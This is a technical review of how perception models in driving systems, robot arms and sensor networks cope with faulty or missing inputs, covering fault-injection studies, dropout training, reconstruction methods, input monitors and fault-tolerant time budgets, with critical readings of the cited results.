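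Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, tested the same faults in both the model and the whole system. Their robot, built on a one-tenth-scale model car, used a camera and a neural network to steer between two lane markings. They injected blur, rain, a cracked lens, speckle noise and colour fringes, each at three intensities. The fringes imitate a lens that bends different colours by different amounts.

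For the open-loop test, the team recorded images during a fault-free drive, distorted them and measured how much the steering commands changed. For the closed-loop test, the robot drove with the fault, and the team measured how far its path departed from the fault-free path. They divided each set of results by its largest value, so the worst fault scores 1 in each column.

| Fault | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
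|---|---|---|
| Colour fringes, slight | 0.991 | 0.166 |
| Colour fringes, medium | 1.000 | 0.520 |
| Speckle noise, medium | 0.779 | 1.000 |
| Speckle noise, extreme | 0.853 | 0.620 |
| Blur, extreme | 0.645 | 0.487 |
| Blur, slight | 0.217 | 0.323 |

Slight colour fringes changed the steering commands more than almost any other fault, but they changed the robot's path the least of all 15 faults. Across all the faults, the correlation between the change in steering commands (the open-loop score) and the change in path is only about 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. An engineer could easily conclude that open-loop scores are useless.

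The closed-loop measurements are too poor to support that. The robot had no position sensor, so Khound and colleagues calculated its path from accelerations and rotations, a method in which small errors grow quickly. They could therefore use only about six seconds of driving, and they ran each test once. In four of the five kinds of fault, the medium intensity appeared to do more harm than the extreme one, which suggests a lot of random error. They acknowledged these problems and gave the closed-loop result only a quarter of the weight in their combined score. The combined score for slight colour fringes is 0.892, which doesn't show that the two tests disagreed.

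### Sensor faults in a complete driving system

Tian and colleagues ran a much larger closed-loop study in simulation, with 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults in Baidu Apollo. For each fault, their tool FADE generated 100 traffic scenarios and searched for harmful settings, such as the angle of a displaced lidar. The search keeps the settings that shorten the time to collision or push the car further from its fault-free path, then varies and recombines them.

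The researchers compared each run with a fault-free one. They concluded that a fault could cause violations in a scenario only if more than five settings were harmful. They repeated the whole experiment ten times. The averages in the table appear to be numbers of scenarios out of 100.

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Turned out of position | 95.0 |
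| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Shifted out of position | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Partly covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Signals from other lidars | 78.6 |
| Wrong white balance | 9.4 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Turned out of position | 0.6 | Loss of laser beams | 60.8 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from a faulty circuit | 51.0 |

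The mildest lidar fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault. The difference was greatest for misalignment caused by a bumpy road, with 0.6 violations for the camera and 95 for the lidar. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo gets distances from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to identify objects. A misaligned lidar still delivers a full set of points, but they put obstacles in the wrong places, and the camera can't correct them. When the camera is misaligned, the lidar still supplies the correct positions.

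These counts don't measure the probability of an accident, because FADE searches for harmful settings. Random settings produced fewer violations in the same scenarios. The figure of 95 means that in nearly every scenario, several different lidar misalignments led to violations. A lidar that slips by a random amount might be less dangerous. The researchers also didn't rate the violations by severity, so failing to reach the destination counts as much as hitting a pedestrian.

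Some of FADE's explanations go further than its data. It attributes Apollo's somewhat better tolerance of lost laser beams to an ability to adapt as a lidar slowly ages. But FADE compares short simulated drives, which can't reproduce years of ageing, and 61 violations in 100 scenarios does not suggest good adaptation. FADE also describes ice as a heavy obstruction of the lens, like snow, although ice caused 2.7 violations and snow 22.6.

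Tian and colleagues also tested faults in which one cause affects more than one sensor. Strong light, which overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar, increased the number of violations because neither sensor could make up for the other. When a fault leaves different parts of the two sensors' data intact, Apollo can often combine those parts.

Tests of the whole system can include sensors that object detection doesn't use, such as the gyroscope, which measures how fast the vehicle is turning. *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025) tested Autoware, a freely available driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Matos made sensors stop producing data or produce severe noise at five points along a route, including a stop sign, a right turn and a pedestrian crossing. Failures of the lidar and the gyroscope led to erratic driving and collisions. Failures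 of other sensors affected Autoware less, which Matos attributes to redundancy and the combination of sensor data.

### Robots that lose sight for a moment

Robot arms show clearly how brief losses add up. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel. A neural network had learned the tasks from human demonstrations. Its inputs were images from three cameras, the motor currents and a written instruction, and it produced actions in batches called chunks.

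For each chunk, there was a 10% chance that zeros replaced the information from all three cameras. At that rate, 88% of attempts at a 20-chunk task will include at least one blind chunk. The ordinary network completed 14 of 30 attempts with its cameras working and 2 of 30 with the interruptions. When a blind chunk arrived, the robot's commands jumped about three times as far as they did for a normal chunk in the same attempt. The researchers saw sudden arm movements and think these may have caused some of the failures.

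A network trained to depend less on vision succeeded 15 times out of 30 in both conditions, but its commands still jumped by a factor of 2.29, so the disturbance remained. Its results on individual tasks also changed, with towel folding and rubbish disposal getting worse and unplugging getting better. With its cameras working, this network failed all five attempts to close the zipper, whereas the ordinary one succeeded three times. A score of 15 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 69%. The ordinary network's collapse is much too large to be due to chance, but the evidence that the other network lost nothing is weaker.

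Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, use pairs of runs to measure what a robot retains. Their benchmark, MAIL-Bench, has 900 simulated kitchen scenes covering 18 tasks. The robot first attempts each scene with all cameras. If it succeeds, the simulator restarts from the same state and switches off a camera, or a group of cameras, after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the robot had needed. The cameras stay off for the rest of the attempt. The share retained is:

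M = successes with the fault / successes with all cameras

The measure counts only scenes that the robot solved with all cameras working, so it separates robustness from general skill. This works only if the runs are repeatable. If a robot succeeds by luck in half of its attempts and the simulator repeats its successful scenes without any fault, the robot will appear to retain only 50% of its successes. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the random choices and checking that the runs with and without the fault match until the cameras fail.

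For each task, they then combine the success rate with all cameras, H, with the nine values of M (three groups of cameras and three start times):

S = (H + M₁ + … + M₉) / 10

General skill has only a tenth of the weight in this score. A robot that solves 10% of the scenes and loses no performance under faults scores 0.91. A robot that solves 90% and retains 60% of that performance scores 0.63, even though it solves 54% of all scenes without its cameras and the first robot solves 10%. H and M are more informative separately when judging whether a robot is fit for work.

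Jiang and colleagues also found that losing the single camera on the robot's wrist could do more harm than losing both wider-view cameras. The wrist camera shows the gripper and the object up close, and the other cameras may not be able to replace that view. The share of cameras lost is therefore a poor measure of a fault's severity.

Averages over tasks can mislead in the same way. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) added a memory to simulated robot arms so that the arms could act on earlier observations when the current one was missing. They state in the paper's summary that the robots keep up to 80% of their best performance when only half of the observations arrive. The table shows the results for one version of the memory in three tasks.

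| Task | Success with all observations | Success with half | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95% | 9% | 9% |
| Press a handle | 82% | 7% | 9% |
| Close a drawer | 54% | 62% | 115% |

The average share retained is 44%, but none of the three tasks had a result near that average. The robot did no worse at closing the drawer, where the apparent improvement may be chance, and it failed almost completely at the other two tasks. The figure of up to 80% therefore cannot be used to predict how a robot with this memory would perform on a new task.

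Noronha and Liang think the drawer is easier because the robot can rely between camera images on its joint positions and the contact forces. In these tests, however, when an observation was lost, the joint positions were set to zero along with everything else. A simpler explanation is that an arm already pushing a drawer can keep pushing, while sliding a plate to a target requires repeated corrections.

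### Large errors without harm, and small ones with it

A model's error usually affects safety through a decision. Suppose a vehicle brakes only when its model's score exceeds 0.6. A fault that lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.68 causes an error of 0.30, but the vehicle still brakes. A fault that lowers it from 0.63 to 0.58 causes an error of only 0.05, but the vehicle does not brake. Judged by average error, the first fault would be six times as bad.

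The white balance fault in Apollo is a real case of this kind. It tints the colours in the image but leaves the shape and position of every object intact. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, a reddish tint made Apollo misclassify a green traffic light as red, so the car stopped and blocked traffic. A yellowish tint made it misclassify a yellow light as green, and the car drove through. On a road without traffic lights, the same fault would probably have no effect. In Gupta's fusion experiment, a substitute value increased the prediction error but also made the alarm go off more often, although the study could not count false alarms.

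The timing of an error matters as well as its size. If noise makes a steering model alternate between one degree too far left and one degree too far right, the errors will largely cancel out as the car moves. A constant error of half a degree to the right has half the root mean square error, but it pushes the car towards the verge at every step until something corrects it. Measures that ignore the sign and order of the errors don't capture this difference. A tester can partly make up for this by also reporting the average signed error and the longest run of errors in the same direction.

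Open-loop tests are still worth running because it is practical to run them for thousands of faults, and they show which part of the system has gone wrong. A closed-loop test may succeed because the controller corrected the error or because the scenario never required the lost sensor, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. A sensible order is to test every fault on recorded data first, then focus closed-loop testing on the faults that changed decisions, along with some that looked harmless. Choosing only the faults with the largest model errors would probably have left out the white balance fault.

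### How far to trust a simulation

The result of a closed-loop simulation depends heavily on how the tester imitates the fault. Tian and colleagues compared their fault models with similar ones from an earlier benchmark, using the same scenarios and search method. A mispositioned lidar caused 52.5 violations with the earlier model and 95.9 with theirs, which both turned and shifted it. Image noise caused 18.6 violations with the earlier model and 33.3 with theirs. They regard the higher numbers as evidence that their method is more effective, but exaggerated faults would also cause more violations, so the numbers don't show that their fault models are more realistic.

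Tian and colleagues also found that rain on both the camera and the lidar caused fewer violations (38.7) than rain, snow or mud on the lidar alone (85.8). Losing part of two sensors should rarely be safer than losing part of one, so the two faults probably differ in strength. They acknowledge that the results could depend on the range of settings they allowed for each fault. The ranking of faults is therefore less certain than it appears from the small variation between the ten repetitions.

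Most of the simulated violations recurred in tests with a real car, but those tests did not include a misted lens or a camera turned out of position, so the finding that Apollo tolerates these faults comes only from simulation. That finding matters more to a safety argument than the violations do, because a company would rely on it when letting a car keep driving with one of these faults.

A team with limited time on a test track should therefore spend some of it on faults that the simulation rated as harmless. If a car completes 60 independent drives with a misted lens and no violation, the true violation rate under those conditions could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. Sixty drives can't confirm the simulated rate of 0.2%, but they would probably reveal whether the simulation was badly wrong.

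## Training and repair methods for missing inputs

Developers can prepare a model for a lost input by hiding inputs during training, reconstructing the missing data, or keeping a separate model for each set of sensors that might remain. In tests, these methods can turn a near-total failure into a usable result. These gains are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, mostly because developers tend to test the same kind of loss they trained for.

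### Why one sensor dominates

Suppose a model estimates the distance to an obstacle from two readings:

distance = a · lidar + b · camera

The lidar has a typical error of 1 metre and the camera one of 3 metres. If the errors are independent, training settles near weights of a = 0.9 for the lidar and b = 0.1 for the camera, which give the smallest error when both sensors work. If the lidar reading then becomes zero, the model places an obstacle 30 metres away at only 3 metres. The camera still measures the distance to within a few metres, but the model gives its reading a weight of only about 0.1.

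Neural networks develop a similar dependence. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the remaining error. Once the lidar part of a network finds most objects, little error is left for the camera part to learn from.

*Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on the nuScenes driving recordings. After ordinary training, its detector, CMT, had an average precision of 69.1% with both lidar and cameras and 0.0% with cameras alone. A version trained only on cameras reached 40.6%, so the combined model, like the models in Xie and colleagues' lidar test, had learned to make little use of the images.

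Yan and colleagues then applied dropout training, giving the detector only camera data in a quarter of the training examples, only lidar data in another quarter, and both in the rest. In *UniBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023) used the same proportions for a different detector. The table gives average precision.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, ordinary training | 69.1% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
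| CMT, dropout training | 70.3% | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| CMT, a separate model for each sensor | – | 62.4% | 40.6% |
| UniBEV, dropout training | 64.2% | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| UniBEV, a separate model for each sensor | – | 57.8% | 36.9% |

Wang and colleagues also varied which sensor they hid during training, always hiding one in half of the examples. When they hid only the cameras, the detector scored 3.0% on cameras alone. When they hid only the lidar, it still scored 45.5% on lidar alone. The lidar part of the detector had learned most of what it needed from examples with both sensors, but the camera part needed training on examples without lidar.

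Dropout training can't make every design work with missing inputs. Yan and colleagues report that TransFusion, for example, fails without lidar because it picks its candidate objects from lidar data.

The distance model shows another limit, which is that no fixed pair of weights works well both when the two sensors are working and when either one is missing. If training hides each sensor in a quarter of the examples, both weights settle near 0.6. For the obstacle at 30 metres, the model then estimates 18 metres with one sensor missing, which is much better than 3, but 36 metres with both sensors working.

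UniBEV therefore divides by the total weight of the working sensors, as in the earlier braking example, for each of the 256 features in its map of the surroundings. Compared with filling the gap with zeros, this raised the detector's average precision over the three sensor combinations only from 51.9% to 52.5%. A neural network can apparently learn most of the adjustment, because it can also detect a missing sensor from a block of zeros.

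### One step of dropout training

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, gives a simple masking rule for a detector with eight input channels. For each channel c in each training example, the program draws a number m_c, which is 0 with probability p = 0.2 and 1 otherwise. It then multiplies the channel's readings by that number:

x̃_c = m_c · x_c

If all eight numbers were 0, the example would contain nothing to learn from, so the rule always keeps at least one channel. A training step then runs as follows, with invented values for the draw and the output:

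1. The program takes a recording of 256 readings per channel, labelled "event".
2. It draws the eight numbers. Channels 2 and 7 get a 0, so zeros replace their readings.
3. The network computes a probability of 0.6 that the recording contains an event.
4. The program calculates the penalty, −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.51. A more confident answer of 0.9 would have cost only 0.11.
5. The program changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The weights that multiply channels 2 and 7 directly stay the same, because their inputs were zero, so the improvement has to come from the other six channels.

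Each training example gets a new mask. Over thousands of steps, each channel is missing a fifth of the time, so the network can't rely on any one of them.

Kurosawa tested the rule on recordings of earthquakes, of small tremors along a fibre-optic cable in a borehole, and of vibrating machinery. His detector, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output stages, so that it can also keep working if it loses internal parts. He compared it with three standard networks trained with the same masks, including the TCN, a convolutional network designed for time series. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

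| Detector | All channels | Four lost | Seven lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON without dropout training | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| CEPHALON with dropout training | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| CNN with dropout training | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| TCN with dropout training | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Transformer with dropout training | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

Dropout training almost eliminated the harm from losing four channels, but with seven lost, CEPHALON did little better than chance. This is partly because training rarely masked seven channels at once. At a masking probability of p = 0.2, about 4.6% of training examples lose exactly four channels, but only about 1 in 12,000 loses seven. With some 20,000 training examples, that is one or two per pass through the data. The two convolutional networks were trained on equally few such examples and did much better, so the design of the network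 matters too.

Kurosawa removed channels at random. But in the borehole, all eight channels come from a single optical fibre, and a break would cut off every channel beyond it. A developer who expects such losses could use masks that remove neighbouring channels together.

*MambaFusion* applied dropout to whole sensors during training, with a probability of 0.15. The model kept 87.9% of its nuScenes detection score without cameras and 79.7% without lidar. This score combines average precision with errors in the position, size, direction and speed of the detected objects. Average precision alone fell further, to 85.2% of its normal value without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. In absolute terms, losing the lidar lowered it from 74.9% to about 50.4%.

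*MambaFusion* does not compare the detector with the same detector trained without masks, so it is unclear how much of this robustness comes from dropout training. It also says the remaining performance preserves "essential safety margins", but an average detection score can't establish a safety margin.

### Separate models and the cost of robustness

A company that trains a separate model for each combination of working sensors needs three models for two sensors, one for both and one for each alone. For twelve sensors it would need 4,095, unless it covered only the most likely losses. The company has to train and test each model, and the vehicle has to detect the loss and switch to the right model.

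The scores for CMT and UniBEV suggest that training a separate model for each sensor often improves precision little. CMT with dropout training reached 94% of the separate camera model's precision and 99% of the separate lidar model's. UniBEV reached 95% and 101%.

Separate models have the advantage that preparing for a failure can't make the main model worse. Evidence is mixed on whether dropout training makes a model worse. CMT's precision with both sensors rose by 1.2 percentage points, and CEPHALON's score didn't change, although it was already too close to perfect to show an improvement. UniBEV scored 64.2% with balanced masks but 60.8% when training never hid the lidar, so badly chosen masks can lower the score. In Brandt and colleagues' MuViS-C benchmark, three training methods meant to prepare a model for faults all increased its error on clean data.

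A small loss of clean accuracy can matter because sensors work most of the time. Suppose an ordinary model misses 1% of pedestrians with all sensors working and 60% without lidar, while a dropout-trained model misses 1.1% and 10%. If the lidar is out for less than about 0.2% of the driving time, the ordinary model misses fewer pedestrians overall.

That calculation would be a poor reason to reject dropout training. The ordinary model's extra misses all occur while the lidar is out, and a car that misses 60% of pedestrians is dangerous for as long as it keeps moving. A company could use the ordinary model while everything works and switch to the dropout-trained one after a loss. Safety would then depend on detecting the loss quickly, so the comparison should include the seconds before the switch.

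### Reconstructing what is missing

Reconstruction leaves the original model in place and tries to supply the input it expects. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, do this with an extra module for finished detectors, whose weights stay fixed. The module stores the features from the last six frames of each sensor. When a sensor drops out, it predicts how the features have changed since the previous frame:

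predicted features = previous features + predicted change

The method then uses features from the other sensor to correct the prediction. If the dropout continues, the predicted features enter the memory as if they were real, and the next prediction uses them. After six missing frames, the memory for that sensor contains only predictions, so errors can accumulate.

In the hardest test, Li and colleagues dropped the cameras and the lidar independently, each with 50% probability in every frame, so both were missing at once in about a quarter of the frames. The table gives average precision.

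| Detector | All inputs | 50% dropped | 50% dropped, with ModalPatch | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 35.5% | 46.3% | 10.8 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7% | 27.7% | 31.4% | 3.7 |
| CMT | 70.1% | 27.2% | 44.2% | 17.0 |
| MEFormer | 71.5% | 27.9% | 44.1% | 16.2 |

Li and colleagues report an average gain of "+11.93%". The increase is in percentage points, from roughly 30% to 42%, so the relative gain is about 40%. All four repaired detectors remained far below their normal precision.

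Dropout training alone might have produced part of the largest gain, which was 17 points. In these tests, CMT scored 0.26% with only cameras, compared with 38.3% after Yan and colleagues' dropout training, so Li and colleagues probably used a version without effective dropout training. UniBEV did have dropout training, and ModalPatch still added 10.8 points, so the two methods can complement each other.

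If each frame drops out independently of the last, interruptions at the 50% rate last only two frames on average. The test therefore imitates a flickering connection reasonably well, but it hardly covers a camera that fails and stays off.

Reconstruction can also use data from neighbouring sensors. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* studies traffic forecasting with networks of road sensors. The model turns each sensor's recent readings into a list of numbers called an embedding, then pools the embeddings into a summary that it uses for every location. Replacing a dead sensor's readings with their training average produces a false embedding, which distorts the summary and worsens the forecasts for working sensors.

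The method predicts a missing sensor's embedding from those of the working sensors, without first reconstructing its readings. Training masks each sensor with a probability of 0.3 and penalises three errors: the forecast error with all sensors, the forecast error with predicted embeddings in place of the missing ones, and the difference between predicted and true embeddings.

On a network of 358 sensors, the ordinary pooled model had 42.9% less error than a model that forecast each sensor from its own history. When half the sensors failed, it had 7.4% more error. With completion, the pooled model's advantage fell only from 43.1% to 42.0%. In two of the networks, completion had 13.9% and 28.6% less error than a method that reconstructed the missing readings from the same working sensors.

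Oddly, the advantage in a third network rose from 40.2% to 49.0% when half the sensors failed, which means the forecasts improved with less data. The study trained each model only twice and doesn't explain the improvement.

The study also concludes that masked training alone is not enough, because switching off completion in the trained model raised the error by 31% to 38%. But the model then received training averages in place of dead sensors' readings, and it had never been trained on such inputs. The result therefore shows that this model depends on its completion step, but not whether ordinary dropout training could do as well. A fairer comparison would train the same forecaster with those averages as masks.

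A reconstruction can look convincing and still be wrong. Suppose a car's camera and lidar both drop out while the road ahead is empty, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb half a second later. The stored frames may show no sign of the pedestrian, so ModalPatch would most likely predict an empty road. It could also keep predicting a car that has already turned off the road, which might cause needless braking.

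Li and colleagues' answer is to estimate the uncertainty of each part of the predicted map and reduce the influence of the less certain parts. This added 1.4 percentage points to UniBEV's precision and 1.0 to CMT's. The module multiplies the weight of each part by

1 − softmax(U)

where U is the map of uncertainties and softmax converts it into shares that add up to 1. If thousands of parts are all equally uncertain, each share is tiny and hardly any weight changes. The formula can therefore favour the more certain parts of a map, but it can't signal that the whole map has become unreliable. The module also estimates uncertainty from the predicted features themselves, which contain no trace of the new pedestrian.

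Developers can measure how often reconstruction goes wrong by hiding a working sensor's data from the model and comparing the model's prediction with that data. They should count errors on suddenly appearing objects separately, since these are rare in ordinary traffic and would have little effect on an average. They can also mark reconstructed data so that the planning software doesn't treat a road predicted to be empty like one the car has observed to be empty.

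### Testing failures that training left out

Dropout training usually replaces a missing input with zeros, and developers usually test the trained model the same way. Good results show that the model has learned to handle zeros, but they provide little evidence that it can handle a frozen image or a biased gauge. Those inputs look like valid data, so they don't indicate that the model should rely on other channels.

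Kurosawa also tested the detectors with random noise, which he had not used in training. When the noise had about 1.8 times the power of the signal, the TCN's AUROC fell to 0.532 and the CNN's to 0.572, while CEPHALON still scored 0.939. The TCN had been the best of the four dropout-trained detectors with four channels missing, but it was the worst under this noise.

Dropout training sometimes helps with a fault it didn't include, such as noise. Under even stronger noise, CEPHALON scored 0.899 with dropout training and 0.603 without it. Kurosawa concludes that the training method is the main cause of CEPHALON's resistance to noise. But the CNN and TCN had the same training and failed, so the training isn't enough by itself. Kurosawa suggests that it works together with CEPHALON's more complex network.

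*MambaFusion* was trained with whole sensors hidden, but apparently not parts of one. When a standard test removed part of the lidar's field of view, its average precision fell to 46.0%, below the 50.4% it achieved with no lidar, so it would have detected objects better with the damaged lidar switched off.

Switching off a faulty sensor also best answers the objection about frozen and biased inputs. If a fault detector recognises the frozen camera, the software can replace its images with the zeros used in training, and the good test results apply again. Latent channel completion also requires fault detection, because it needs a list of failed sensors and offers no protection against a faulty one that keeps sending plausible values. In both cases, the safety claim depends on the fault detector as well as the model.

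Developers keep a held-out failure mode out of training and use it only to test how the model performs when the fault detector misses a fault. For example, a team might train on blank sensor inputs and hold out frozen images and a half-covered lidar. The team should choose the held-out modes before training begins and not use them to select a model or adjust the masks. If it retrains the model because of a poor result on one of these modes, that mode is no longer held out, and the next version needs a new one.

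If the model copes with frozen images, the team has evidence that it is robust to more than blank inputs, but not that it can handle a slow drift. If it fails, safety depends on detecting a frozen camera before the car acts on its images.

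## Detecting a lost input and falling back in time

A monitor is software that checks whether the model's inputs are still usable. When it finds a fault, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or handing over to a person. A team that tests the model, the monitor and the fallback separately can still miss dangerous problems in how they work together.

Suppose a car's model works well when zeros replace the camera images, and its monitor detects a frozen camera within two seconds, after which the software sends the zeros. Each part passes its own test. But until the monitor detects the fault, the model receives frozen images, which neither its training nor its tests included. At 20 metres per second, the car can travel up to 40 metres in that time.

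A complete test starts with the fault and ends when the car is safe, and the real monitor has to find the fault without help. Brandt and colleagues got the best result in their benchmark from a dropout-trained model paired with a detector, but they assumed that the detector never fails.

### What each kind of monitor misses

| Monitor | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out | Raises an alarm if no message arrives for a set time | Black images, frozen readings and other wrong values that arrive on schedule |
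| Range check | Rejects values outside fixed limits | Any wrong value inside the limits |
| Rate check | Rejects changes faster than the quantity can really change | Slow drifts, frozen values and constant errors present from the start |
| Cross-sensor comparison | Compares sensors that should agree | Faults that affect both sensors alike, and errors smaller than the allowed difference |
| Learned health monitor | Uses a model trained to tell healthy data from degraded data | Kinds of degradation missing from its training data |

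For a camera that sends ten frames per second, a time-out of 0.35 seconds tolerates two missing frames in a row and raises an alarm at the third. The time-out doesn't raise an alarm if the camera's driver software crashes and keeps resending the last frame. Checking a frame counter or a time stamp detects the repeated frame, unless the driver puts a new time stamp on it.

A monitor can also raise an alarm when a reading stays the same for too long. This detects many frozen channels, because real readings usually vary a little. But a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees may correctly report 84 for an hour in a well-regulated tank.

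If two sensors disagree, the software can detect that something is wrong but can't determine which reading to use. With three, it can use the majority reading. Neither arrangement helps if the sensors share a fault, as when two pressure gauges on one blocked pipe show the same wrong pressure.

Some learned monitors can recognise faults that are hard to describe in a rule, such as mud over part of an image. Others predict one channel from the rest and raise an alarm when the real reading is too far from the prediction. Both kinds need testing like any other learned model. If a monitor uses the same camera images as the main model, an unusual scene may mislead both.

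### Wrong values that look right

A frozen or biased reading inside the normal range is the hardest fault to detect, because it can only be found by comparing the reading with something else. If a monitor compares two thermometers and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 5 degrees, a constant error of 4 degrees in one of them never triggers the alarm. If one reading drifts by d degrees per second, the alarm comes after 5/d seconds, so a drift of 0.1 degrees per second goes undetected for 50 seconds.

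When a reading freezes, the difference grows only as fast as the true temperature changes. While the tank's temperature is steady, the fault can go unnoticed for days and do no harm. The fault matters once the tank begins to overheat, but the monitor can't detect it until the temperature has moved by 5 degrees.

Lowering the limit helps only up to a point. If two healthy thermometers sometimes differ by 3 degrees because they sit in different parts of the tank, a limit of 2 degrees will cause false alarms.

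The model has to cope with every error that the monitor lets through. If the monitor's limit is 5 degrees, testers should therefore inject constant errors just below 5 degrees, upwards and downwards, and check that the model's output is still safe. If the monitor checks each channel separately, they should also inject errors of this size on several channels at once.

### The time budget

The fault-tolerant time interval, T, is the longest time a fault can persist before a hazard can arise. Within it, the system has to detect the fault, decide on a response and carry the response out until it reaches a safe state:

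t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ T

Suppose a car steers by camera at 20 metres per second. The image freezes just as the car reaches a bend with a radius of 500 metres, which leaves the steering pointed straight ahead. After t seconds, the car's distance from its proper path is about:

(20t)² / (2 × 500) = 0.4t² metres

If the car is 0.9 metres from the edge of its lane, it crosses the edge after 1.5 seconds, so T is 1.5 seconds. The times in the table are invented to show how the budget works.

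| Stage | Duration | Time since the fault | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the monitor recognises repeated frames | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Decision: the software rejects the camera and selects backup steering | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 8 m |
| Manoeuvre: the car lines up with the lane again, using lidar and a map | 0.8 s | 1.2 s | 24 m |

The car is following its lane again with 0.3 seconds to spare, and can then slow down and look for a place to stop. If the fallback were an alert to the driver instead, it would sound at 0.4 seconds. A driver who needed only two seconds to understand the alert and steer would take over at 2.4 seconds, when the car would be 2.3 metres off its path.

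The interval depends on the situation. On a straight road it might be many seconds. In the same bend, the car would cross the edge after 0.75 seconds at 40 metres per second, and after 3 seconds at 10 metres per second. A safety claim has to use the shortest interval that can occur in the stated conditions of use. Slowing down is a sensible first response when the monitor's output is uncertain, because halving the speed doubles the time left to detect the loss and fall back.

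To check the time budget, a tester records when the fault starts, when the monitor raises the alarm, when the software changes mode, when the alert or manoeuvre begins and when the car reaches a safe state. The slowest runs matter more than the average, because one late detection can cause a crash. The tester should also slightly vary when the fault starts. At ten frames per second, a camera failure just after a frame is sent can go unnoticed for up to 0.1 seconds longer than a failure just before.

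### Missed losses and false alarms

A more sensitive monitor detects faults sooner, but it also flags healthy data more often. Suppose a monitor checks a camera ten times per second, and 1% of checks wrongly indicate a fault. If a single bad check raises an alarm, the driver gets 360 false alarms an hour. If the monitor waits for three bad checks in a row and the errors are independent, the rate falls to about one every 28 hours. The wait adds 0.2 seconds to the detection time, which is two thirds of the spare time in the steering example.

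The true rate would probably be higher, since errors are rarely independent. Low sun, for example, can cause a monitor to make errors for minutes at a time. Even at one false alarm every 28 hours, 36 out of 37 alarms are false if the camera fails once in 1,000 hours. A driver who has learned this may ignore a real alarm.

When the fallback is automatic braking, a false alarm can cause a crash. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after reports that its vehicles had braked suddenly and unexpectedly, leading to rear-end collisions. The investigation ended with a recall. The documents in the case don't attribute the braking to an input monitor, but a monitor that stops the car too readily would create the same danger.

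A test report should give missed faults, detection times and false alarms for the same detector settings. Engineers can measure the first two by injecting faults. To measure false alarms, they need many hours of fault-free driving that includes tunnels, low sun and other harmless conditions that can look like faults. If they change the detection threshold to improve one result, they have to measure all three again.

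### Operating modes in a racing car

A system often has options between carrying on as normal and stopping. Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence through a World-Model-Centric Autonomous Racing*, describe a three-mode monitor for a full-size driverless racing car. In normal mode the car races without restrictions. In degraded mode it drives more slowly and plans more cautiously. In an emergency stop it brakes at once and holds its heading as well as it can.

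The mode depends on five signals. An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, measures acceleration and rotation. Satellite positioning and a lidar each give the car's position on the track. Wheel sensors measure speed, and so does a separate instrument made by Kistler. Each signal has an availability flag s, which is 1 if the signal is valid and up to date and 0 if it has dropped out. The two position sources back each other up:

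s(position) = s(satellite) or s(lidar)

The rule then selects the mode:

- emergency stop if the IMU, the position or the wheel speed is unavailable
- degraded if the IMU and the position are available but the Kistler speed is not
- normal if the IMU, the position and the Kistler speed are all available

These conditions overlap. If only the wheel speed fails, the car meets the conditions for both an emergency stop and normal mode, because the normal-mode condition doesn't mention wheel speed. Shan and colleagues clearly intend a stop, since they explain that the car can't continue normally without wheel-speed information. But if the code checked the normal condition first, the car would keep racing.

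Five flags have 32 possible combinations, so a team can test every one. If the emergency stop takes priority, three combinations lead to normal mode, three to degraded mode and 26 to a stop. Six of those 26 also meet the conditions for normal or degraded mode. The table shows the most informative cases.

| Lost signal | Expected mode | Why it is worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Normal | The lidar becomes the only source of position |
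| Lidar | Normal | The car also uses its lidar to detect other cars |
| Satellite position and lidar | Emergency stop | The car no longer has a measured position |
| Kistler speed | Degraded | Other checks use this signal and could force a stop |
| Wheel speed | Emergency stop | The condition for normal mode also applies |
| Wheel speed and Kistler speed | Emergency stop | The condition for degraded mode also applies |
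| IMU | Emergency stop | The car has to hold its heading without its rotation sensor |

Losing the lidar may be the most dangerous case. The monitor covers only the car's own position and motion, for which satellite positioning can replace the lidar. But the car detects its opponents by combining lidar and radar, so if the whole lidar fails, the rule keeps the car at full speed with a poorer view of the traffic. A tester should disconnect the lidar with another car close ahead and check whether anything else in the software slows the car down.

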